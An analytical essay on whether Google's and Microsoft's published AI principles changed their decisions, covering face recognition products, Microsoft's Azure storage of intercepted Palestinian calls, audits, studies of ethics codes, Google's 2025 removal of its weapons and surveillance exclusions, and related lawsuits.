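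Microsoft forbids imitating politicians outright, perhaps because a label on a fake presidential message could easily get lost when people share it, and the fake Biden call in New Hampshire needed to fool voters for only a day or two. But the rule also prevents a member of parliament who loses her voice to an illness from using Microsoft's service to get it back, even if she tells everyone that the voice is artificial.

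### Google's narrower face recognition products

Google relied less on promises from customers and more on limits in the product. Businesses in several industries had asked its cloud division for face recognition. In December 2018, Google said it would hold off on a general-purpose service until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". With a general-purpose service, the customer supplies the faces, and Google might not be able to tell whether they belong to employees entering an office or people who attended a protest.

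Google then looked for narrower products. It developed Celebrity Recognition because media companies wanted to search their huge film and video archives. Google tested the service for fairness and hired BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, to assess it. BSR warned that customers could repurpose the service for surveillance and recommended several limits, which the product team adopted.

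Google built Face Match, the optional face recogniser on its home display, because users wanted personal settings on a shared device. The device could already tell people apart by voice, so it may not have needed a camera as well.

| Product | Risk | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity Recognition | A customer searches for a private person | Customers can't add anyone to the list, even for their own use |
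| Celebrity Recognition | The list grows to include people who are barely famous | A narrow definition of "celebrity" |
| Celebrity Recognition | A customer analyses security-camera footage | Terms of service and a narrow definition of "professionally produced" content |
| Celebrity Recognition | A police force or stalker buys the service | Access only for vetted media companies |
| Celebrity Recognition | A celebrity objects | An opt-out and a way to complain |
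| Face Match | The camera recognises people who never wanted it to | Off until a user reads a notice and turns it on |
| Face Match | Someone steals or demands a central store of faces | An encrypted face model on the device, which does the matching itself |

The closed list is probably the best of these choices. Even a customer who lies on every form can't use the service to find his neighbour, because his neighbour isn't on the list. The definition of a celebrity matters because it determines who can be found. A definition as loose as the one behind MS-Celeb-1M could put journalists and activists on the list, and a government might want to find them in old footage.

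Face Match protects the person who sets it up better than it protects guests. A dinner guest doesn't see the notice or choose the setting, yet the camera may have to analyze her face to determine that she isn't a member of the household. Google's promise that Face Match sends no video or images to Google applies only after setup, so some images may leave the device while a user is enrolling.

Matching on the device also means that Google can't see how people use the feature. That trade-off is worth making in a kitchen, where the device can recognise only a few people and misuse can do fairly limited harm, but it is much riskier when the customer is an army.

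### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

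+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Azure let Unit 8200 keep the calls of millions of people, whereas it previously had room only for those of tens of thousands of suspects. The unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour". Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equal to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said that officers used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and to find excuses for arrests in the West Bank. Several also said that the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

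The Associated Press had already reported early in 2025 that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance (Fortune, May 2025). In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Nine days after the August report, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

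On 25 September, Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's public account confirms much less than the journalists reported:

| Question | What journalists reported | Microsoft's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who was the customer? | Unit 8200 | A unit of the defence ministry, which Smith did not name |
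| What did it store? | Millions of intercepted calls | Evidence supports "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands |
| Did it use AI? | The military transcribed and translated intelligence | Yes, but Smith did not say for what |
| What were the recordings for? | Air strikes, arrests and blackmail | No finding published in September |
| Who at Microsoft knew? | Managers in Israel had fairly clear indications | The company was unaware of the surveillance |

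Smith justified the decision with Microsoft's terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. He didn't cite the six AI principles or the Responsible AI Standard, which makes sense because the ministry had agreed to the terms and not to the principles. Smith did not say outright that the unit had broken the terms, but sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had, according to Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

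The Israeli army's account is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. After the August report, an army spokesperson told +972 Magazine that Microsoft was not helping, and had not helped, the army store or process data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft said it had found evidence of both storage and AI use.

### What the cut-off achieved

The cut-off may have come too late to make much difference. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* cites a Guardian report that the unit seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said the decision would do "no damage" to the army's capabilities, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025).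 Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

Outsiders can't check this either. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* complained that Microsoft had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which were still running.

Still, the decision showed that a company can withdraw technology from a state's spy agency. Lawfare described it as a sign that private companies, as well as governments, may have "kill switches" for state surveillance. Cutting off access works far better for some services than for others. If Microsoft turns off a transcription service, the customer can't transcribe anything more with it, but a customer who learns in advance that it will lose storage can copy its recordings elsewhere.

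### Why Microsoft didn't find it first

Journalists exposed the surveillance, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information from sources that Microsoft couldn't use itself. Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content in such investigations, and neither the company nor Covington opened the ministry's files. They worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Those records can show how much storage a customer bought, but the price of storage is the same whether it holds phone calls or videos.

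Microsoft also can't see what customers do with its software on their own computers, or what the Israeli government does on clouds run by other companies. Microsoft's Limited Access approval process wouldn't have helped much, because it doesn't cover ordinary cloud storage.

The privacy promise makes the ban on surveillance hard to enforce, but it is good in most cases. A hospital wouldn't want Microsoft's staff to listen to its patients, and a provider that searched everyone's files for misuse would itself be carrying out mass surveillance.

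Privacy doesn't fully explain the failure, though. In September, Microsoft found its evidence in records it already had, without reading any of the customer's files. The journalists had also relied partly on Microsoft's own documents, one of which described daily contact between the company's engineers and the unit. A better first review might have found this evidence. But heavy storage use by an army isn't suspicious in itself, and the reviewers in May didn't have the detailed allegations that came in August.

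Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that senior people at Microsoft also worried that some employees in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew. The inquiry examined whether some of them had felt torn between the company and the army. The head of the Israeli business left in 2026, as did several other managers. Microsoft's summary of the inquiry doesn't mention the departures.

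That summary, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, appeared in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. The company said it would review national security contracts more carefully before signing them and reexamine how it handles employees with security clearances from foreign governments. It also promised clearer guidance for staff and periodic checks on how its policies apply when a project or political situation changes. Employees can now anonymously report concerns about the use of its technology.

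The reporting channel is probably the most useful of these steps, since some employees evidently knew more than headquarters did. But it will help only if managers act on the reports. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* points out that outside journalism and the legal review, rather than staff criticism, triggered Microsoft's action. Employees had complained loudly, and their concerns helped prompt the first review, which found nothing.

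### What an auditor should ask for

According to *Risky Business* (2025), 59 Microsoft shareholders with more than $80 million in shares proposed on 1 July 2025, before the Guardian's report, that the company publish a report on how well its checks detect misuse by customers such as armies. An auditor could start by examining the company's records of approvals, refusals and suspensions.

For limited access, the auditor should ask how many customers applied for each use, how many Microsoft refused, and why. The auditor should also read a sample of the files to see what the reviewers checked besides the form. If they only confirmed that the applicant had an account team and had ticked an approved use, a dishonest customer would have been approved. The auditor could also test the voice check by trying to enrol a few consenting volunteers with old recordings and cloned statements.

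For each suspension, the auditor needs to know which rule the customer broke, which services Microsoft turned off, whether the customer came back through another subscription, and who first noticed the problem. If journalists or victims were the first to notice in nearly every case, the company's own monitoring isn't finding much.

The time taken to detect misuse should be measured separately from the time taken to respond. In the Israeli case, Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after the Guardian's report, which is fairly quick for a legal review of a government customer. But engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 were reportedly designing the system in early 2022, so the misuse could have gone on for up to three and a half years before outsiders exposed it. A company that reported only the 50 days would look much better than it should. An average detection time would also exclude any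 misuse that nobody has found.

An auditor can look for some unapproved uses without reading any content, by comparing what customers said they would do with how much they use the service. For example, a hotel with 200 rooms that has approval to check guests in by face would need about 12,000 checks a month if every room had two new guests every night. If Microsoft's billing records showed 3 million checks, the hotel would be using the service for something else.

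The company could make the same comparison for storage if it asked high-risk customers to state a purpose. Microsoft said in August 2025 that its work with Unit 8200 was about cybersecurity and that the unit had tested how well Azure protected data. A security test shouldn't need thousands of terabytes, so a reviewer who saw that much storage on the unit's account would have had good reason to ask what it was for.

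## Judging whether the principles changed what researchers did

Google withheld its text-to-speech models and Microsoft turned down a police request, and both companies partly credit their AI principles. But a company can also withhold a model because it wants to sell access to it, or turn down a customer because it fears bad publicity. To credit a principle with a decision, an outsider needs evidence that the company would have decided differently without the principle.

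### Six questions for any clause

Anyone can test a sentence in a company's principles, or a rule beneath them, by asking six questions:

1. Who decides whether a project complies?
2. When do they decide, and can the team still change the project at that point?
3. What written record do they work from and leave behind?
4. What happens if a team breaks the rule?
5. Who outside the company can see whether the team complied?
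6. Would the team have acted differently if the rule hadn't existed?

The first five questions are about whether a rule could work, and only the sixth is about whether it did. Researchers would always comply with a rule against building something that nobody wanted to build, but the rule wouldn't change what they did.

The answer is very different for two of Google's rules. The first, which was part of its principles from 2018 to 2025, excluded surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". The second is its later decision not to open-source text-to-speech models.

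| Question | Surveillance exclusion | Text-to-speech rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Reviewers, case by case | Senior executives, once for all teams |
| When? | Whenever a project reaches review | Before anyone publishes a model |
| On what record? | Internal case files | Internal case files and a public statement of the rule |
| What follows a breach? | Google doesn't say | Google doesn't say, and it couldn't recall the model |
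| Who outside can see it? | Almost nobody, unless someone leaks | Anyone who looks for Google speech models to download |
| Would the team have acted otherwise? | Very hard to tell | Perhaps, but Google also sells speech generation |

Google never specified which norms its surveillance exclusion referred to, and Fortune (2018) noted that the United States was rewriting many such norms at the time. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about a camera system that follows shoppers around a mall without either of them breaking the rule. The text-to-speech rule requires much less judgement because reviewers only have to check whether a team has published the model.

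Even the clearer rule does badly on the sixth question. Meta and OpenAI also held back voice-cloning models, though Google's rule didn't apply to them. Microsoft had principles much like Google's and still released VibeVoice. The wording of a company's principles evidently doesn't determine what the company will do with a speech model.

Decisions to give up sales are better evidence. Google held off on a general-purpose face recognition service although businesses had asked for one, and Microsoft took its emotion and gender classifiers away from existing customers. But fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led to the same decisions.

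The most convincing evidence would be a series of dated documents showing, for example, that a team planned in March to publish a model's weights, a reviewer objected in April and cited one of the company's principles, and the team dropped the plan in May. Large companies probably have records like these, but they publish only the cases they choose.

### An experiment on a code of ethics

An experiment can answer the sixth question more directly, because it can compare people who saw a rule with similar people who didn't. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to test the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body.

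Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. In each of 11 situations, everyone then chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One situation was based on the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected emissions tests and made diesel cars run more cleanly during them.

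The code made no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the code or spent time on the page describing the company. Leaving out the two students who apparently hadn't read the code didn't change the result.

But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the situation about collecting users' data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second action, compared with 46% of the others. With only about 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that 13-point difference runs from -6 to 32 points, so the code might have had no effect or changed the minds of as many as a fifth of the developers. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a general statement.

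*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites this experiment and several other studies to argue that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. McNamara and colleagues also describe earlier research in other fields as mixed, with several studies finding that people who had a code made fewer unethical choices and others finding no significant effect.

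A company's principles also differ greatly from the ACM code because, unlike a professional body, a company can make a team fill in a form and let reviewers stop the project. McNamara and colleagues tested only the effect of reading the code, and their participants decided alone, with no manager or deadline. In real companies, developers don't make some of the most important choices. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) treats whether to build a tool at all as a question of business ethics that a development team shouldn't have to settle.

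The researchers also found, though they hadn't set out to test it, that none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to write the software. The students weren't randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and people who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Still, the result suggests that engineers might learn more from real cases, such as the traffic-stop system that Microsoft refused to support, than from a list of values.

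A company could test its own rules much better by taking 200 projects that wouldn't normally get a central review, reviewing a random 100 of them, and counting how many teams in each group changed their data, tests or release plans. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have published anything like this.

### What ethics staff and engineers describe

Interviews can show what happens to a rule inside a company, though they can't measure its effect. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One of the study's four researchers was at Google Research.

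Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff, but the staff usually had no authority to require changes. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when a serious change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team getting in the way" of a launch. Academics had publicly criticised one large company several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but a director there said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because fairness issues rarely surfaced.

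The staff also had trouble proving that their work was worth the cost. One doctoral student had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to find evidence that leaving a harm unfixed would cost the company more than fixing it, and he never saw anyone find any. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. Microsoft requires teams to set their own targets, so they have a score to reach, although it may not be a good one.

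Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The same intern's team had three bosses in three months, and staff who relied on personal contacts had to start again each time. Google has moved its reviewers repeatedly, and *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams. Microsoft said in its defence that the individual workers had moved into product teams. That could get them involved earlier, but they might then report to the people whose launches they would have to delay.

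Ali and colleagues call this pattern "decoupling", a gap between a company's policies, its staff's daily work and the results. They can't say how common it is. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They don't name the companies, so the interviews aren't evidence that Microsoft's or Google's rules in particular fail.

The interviews also show why an effect might be hard to see. One woman who had worked on ethics at several companies said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. If a team then fixed its speech recogniser for people with strong accents, its records would show an improvement in quality. Nobody could tell from those records whether the principles had contributed, for example by leading the company to hire her.

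*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns they had faced at work, and interviewed 21 of them. Seventeen described concerns about military uses, 14 about privacy and 11 about surveillance. One machine-learning researcher was working on software to identify people in pictures, and the only uses he could think of were in places like borders, airports and police stations. He persuaded his managers to switch to software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. He raised bias and surveillance with them, but argued mainly that the team didn't have enough people for the harder task.

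His concern clearly changed a piece of vision research, but his account doesn't mention a company principle. Another engineer quoted the organisation's code of ethics when asking senior managers either to spend more on vetting the employers in a job-matching app or to slow the project down. The engineer recalled that, after they raised an ethical concern, a director warned them that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

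A more specific rule gave staff better protection. One respondent's employer had a policy that nobody had to work on software for military use. Under a rule like that, an engineer can refuse without having to persuade a manager that the project is wrong, though the project can still go ahead with somebody else.

People chose whether to answer this survey, and Widder and colleagues warn that it can't show how common any concern is. Only 35 of the 115 respondents worked at firms with 1,000 or more employees. An engineer whose company quietly fixed the problem would also have had less reason to respond than one who had resigned in protest.

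### What patents reveal about vision research

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues examined what vision researchers produced rather than what they said about it. According to Nature Asia (2025), their study in *Nature* covered more than 19,000 research papers and more than 23,000 patents. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, reported a fivefold increase in computer vision papers linked to later surveillance patents. Microsoft produced the most surveillance work, ahead of Carnegie Mellon University and MIT.

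Microsoft's position in that ranking is embarrassing for a company with a privacy principle, but it isn't good evidence that the principle failed. The documents span four decades, and Microsoft has had its principles for only the last few years. A laboratory can also reach the top of such a list by publishing a lot, and the whole field grew enormously over the same period. A patent shows that someone thought of a use for an idea, but it doesn't show that anyone built it or that the original researchers approved.

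The findings about language may be more useful to reviewers. Kalluri and colleagues found that researchers often write "object" when the objects include people. A reviewer might approve a system that "tracks objects in public spaces" without much thought, but would probably think harder about one that "tracks people".

To test company principles with this kind of data, researchers would have to compare similar laboratories before and after 2018. Suppose that the share of a company's vision papers linked to surveillance patents fell from 50% to 42%, while the share at universities without such principles fell from 50% to 44%. The principles could then plausibly account for about 2 of the 8 percentage points. The comparison with universities is essential because patents take years to appear, so recent papers from any laboratory would have fewer links to surveillance patents than older ones.

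Nobody seems to have published such a comparison in 2026. The closest work from that year is probably Nishi and colleagues' study of flagged papers, but it concerns conference reviewers, not employers.

### Google deletes its exclusions

A before-and-after study would also have to allow for changes in the principles. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad principles, which it calls bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

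| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No technology whose principal purpose is to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| Human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence "to align with" those principles |
| Benefits and risks | Benefits should substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same |
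| Bias | Avoid unjust effects on people, with a list of characteristics such as race and income | Testing and safeguards to "avoid unfair bias" |
| Privacy | An opportunity for notice and consent | "Promoting privacy and security" |

Google's new principles keep the comparison of benefits and risks almost word for word, but Google can now apply it to a weapon as it would to a translation app. The 2018 text ruled out building weapons, however useful they might be. The wording on human rights is arguably broader than before, because the old exclusion covered only technologies whose purpose conflicted with those rights. But the new wording sets a goal, so a team can fall short of it without breaking a rule.

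The promise of notice and consent is gone too. It was vague, but a reviewer could have used it to ask a team working with voices or faces how it planned to get consent.

Google explained the change in a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and called for companies and governments to work together on AI that "supports national security". They added that Google still had product policies and terms of use.

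The national security argument is probably the real reason Google dropped the exclusion on weapons. The first two reasons explain why Google might want to rewrite an old document, but not why it had to drop the exclusion, since a company can refuse to build weapons no matter how many people use AI.

The blog post doesn't mention the deleted promises. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that when journalists asked about the promises, a Google spokesperson referred to the post. It added that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by an American privacy group, objected that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language and urged the company to honour the original ones.

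EPIC's criticism is fair. The surveillance exclusion was vague, but Google still changed who has to make the argument when it deleted it. Before 2025, a manager who wanted to sell a surveillance system had to explain why it didn't violate international norms, whereas now a critic inside the company has to show that the risks are too great.

Fortune (2026) reported that several employees had publicly criticised Google's AI deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company had affirmed that it "can't veto usage" and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. Turner opposes the deal, but if his description is accurate, Google can't keep Hassabis and Manyika's promise to weigh the benefits and risks of specific work when the customer is the Pentagon.

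### The drone-video complaint

A former employee claims that Google broke the exclusions while they were still in force. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes a confidential complaint that this person filed in August 2025 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors.

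According to internal documents in the complaint, Google's cloud division received a support request in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint calls a military contractor. The customer wanted Gemini, Google's main AI model, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video more reliably. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the customer reported that the problem had resolved itself.

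Google denies that it violated its principles. A spokesperson said that staff had answered a general question with standard help-desk information, as they would for any customer. The account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, which Google said "makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible".

The argument about spending is weak. The Washington Post notes that Google's video analysis service tracks objects for 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for another 22 hours of footage. This is only a rough guide, since the request concerned Gemini, which may have cost more or less, but 22 hours of drone video could matter a great deal to the people in it. The exclusions also had no minimum size. Google had promised to consider scale when judging whether a use was acceptable, but that promise was in the seventh objective,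 not in the list of things it would never do.

Google could have argued instead that software for spotting vehicles isn't a weapon, and that armies often watch an area from the air without violating any norm. That reading of the two clauses is reasonable, but it would have been awkward for the company because Project Maven, which had led Google to write the principles, also involved analysing drone footage.

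Nobody has established that Google broke its rules. The complaint links the request to operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence for this. CloudEx and the Israeli military didn't respond to The Washington Post, and the SEC declined to comment. The SEC doesn't have to investigate every complaint it receives.

The whistleblower also said that many of their projects had gone through Google's internal ethics review, which they called "robust". This praise is more credible from someone accusing the company than from its own progress reports. It also fits the rest of the account. A support request about an existing product would never reach a review of new projects and launches, so in practice whoever answered the customer's messages decided whether the principles applied.

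The complaint also shows how a voluntary promise can gain some legal force. Google had included its policies in federal filings, so the former employee argues that the company misled investors and regulators when it contradicted those policies. If the SEC accepted that argument, a company would take a legal risk whenever it published a specific promise. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, but they might also write vaguer ones.

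### Privacy lawsuits and the EU's bans

Laws do much better than principles on the questions about breaches and outside visibility, because a company can't decide for itself whether it has complied. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of a person's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is reckless or intentional.

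Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case, over software that suggested the names of people in photographs. A judge approved the settlement in February 2021. That November, the company announced that it would switch the system off and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation. The lawsuit may therefore not have been decisive, but few voluntary principles have preceded a change that large. In 2024 the company, by then called Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims.

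State laws don't apply to all research, though. The people who sued IBM over its Diversity in Faces dataset also sued Microsoft, which had downloaded it. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for Microsoft because the relevant conduct hadn't taken place mainly in Illinois.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking its bans, which have applied since February 2025. The Act bans building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans using biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race or religion, and it tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

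The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore publish a paper on detecting boredom in office workers' faces, although an employer could not legally use the method. Company principles can cover such research, because a company's reviewers can object to a paper before anyone builds a product from it.

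The bans also make it harder to tell what the principles achieved. Microsoft's customer code forbids both untargeted scraping for face databases and emotion inference, and it was introduced the same month the EU's bans took effect. The law probably explains some of that wording. But Microsoft had stopped offering its emotion classifier to new customers in 2022, well before the law required anything, and its emotion rule isn't limited to workplaces and schools. That rule is therefore one of the more likely cases of a principle making a difference, even if Microsoft expected regulation.

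### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

Outside auditors could see much more than a court or a journalist usually does. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord of voluntary commitments with the White House, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

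The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would presumably gain from stricter requirements, but the question is a good one, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. The accord would do more if the companies had to publish auditors' recommendations and say which ones they had rejected.

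For speech and vision research, the scope of the commitments may be the bigger problem. They cover the safety of AI models, so an auditor could check them thoroughly without asking whether the people in a face dataset had agreed to be there. Microsoft, which has the most detailed published rules of any of the companies, isn't among the six signatories.

### Public relations or grounds for refusal

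Critics call principles that change nothing "ethics washing". They charge, as Widder and colleagues summarise it, that companies publish voluntary principles to improve their reputation and avoid regulation, then carry on as before. Google is a good example for the critics, because it announced its exclusions when its staff were protesting and deleted them when the US government wanted closer cooperation on defence.

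Microsoft's history is harder to reconcile with the charge that companies only wanted to avoid regulation. It called for a national law on face recognition and stopped selling the technology to American police pending such a law. But a large company may ask for a law in the hope of getting one it finds acceptable, so this doesn't disprove the charge.

The motive may matter less than the critics think. Even if executives approve principles purely for publicity, an engineer can later quote them in a meeting. This is the best argument for having principles, and some evidence supports it. The Google researcher who had found ways to fool a deepfake detector asked for a review, and Google then withheld the model that would have made the attack easier. The former employee who filed the drone-video complaint with a federal regulator based it on two of the exclusions.

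But quoting the principles works only if managers have a reason to listen. Staff at Google stopped the work on Project Maven before there were any principles to quote, because thousands of them objected at once. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) documents 150 collective actions by technology workers and argues that employees can counterbalance a company's pursuit of growth and profit. Their power also has limits. Google fired more than 50 workers in April 2024 after protests against its work with the Israeli government, according to a group that represents them.

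An employee who objects alone has much less power than a crowd and so needs a written rule more. Ali and colleagues found that people who spoke up about ethics took on considerable personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups. A clear clause lets such an employee say that a project breaks the company's own policy, which is easier to defend than a personal objection. Since February 2025, a Google employee who sees a request like CloudEx's can no longer cite the exclusions on weapons and surveillance.
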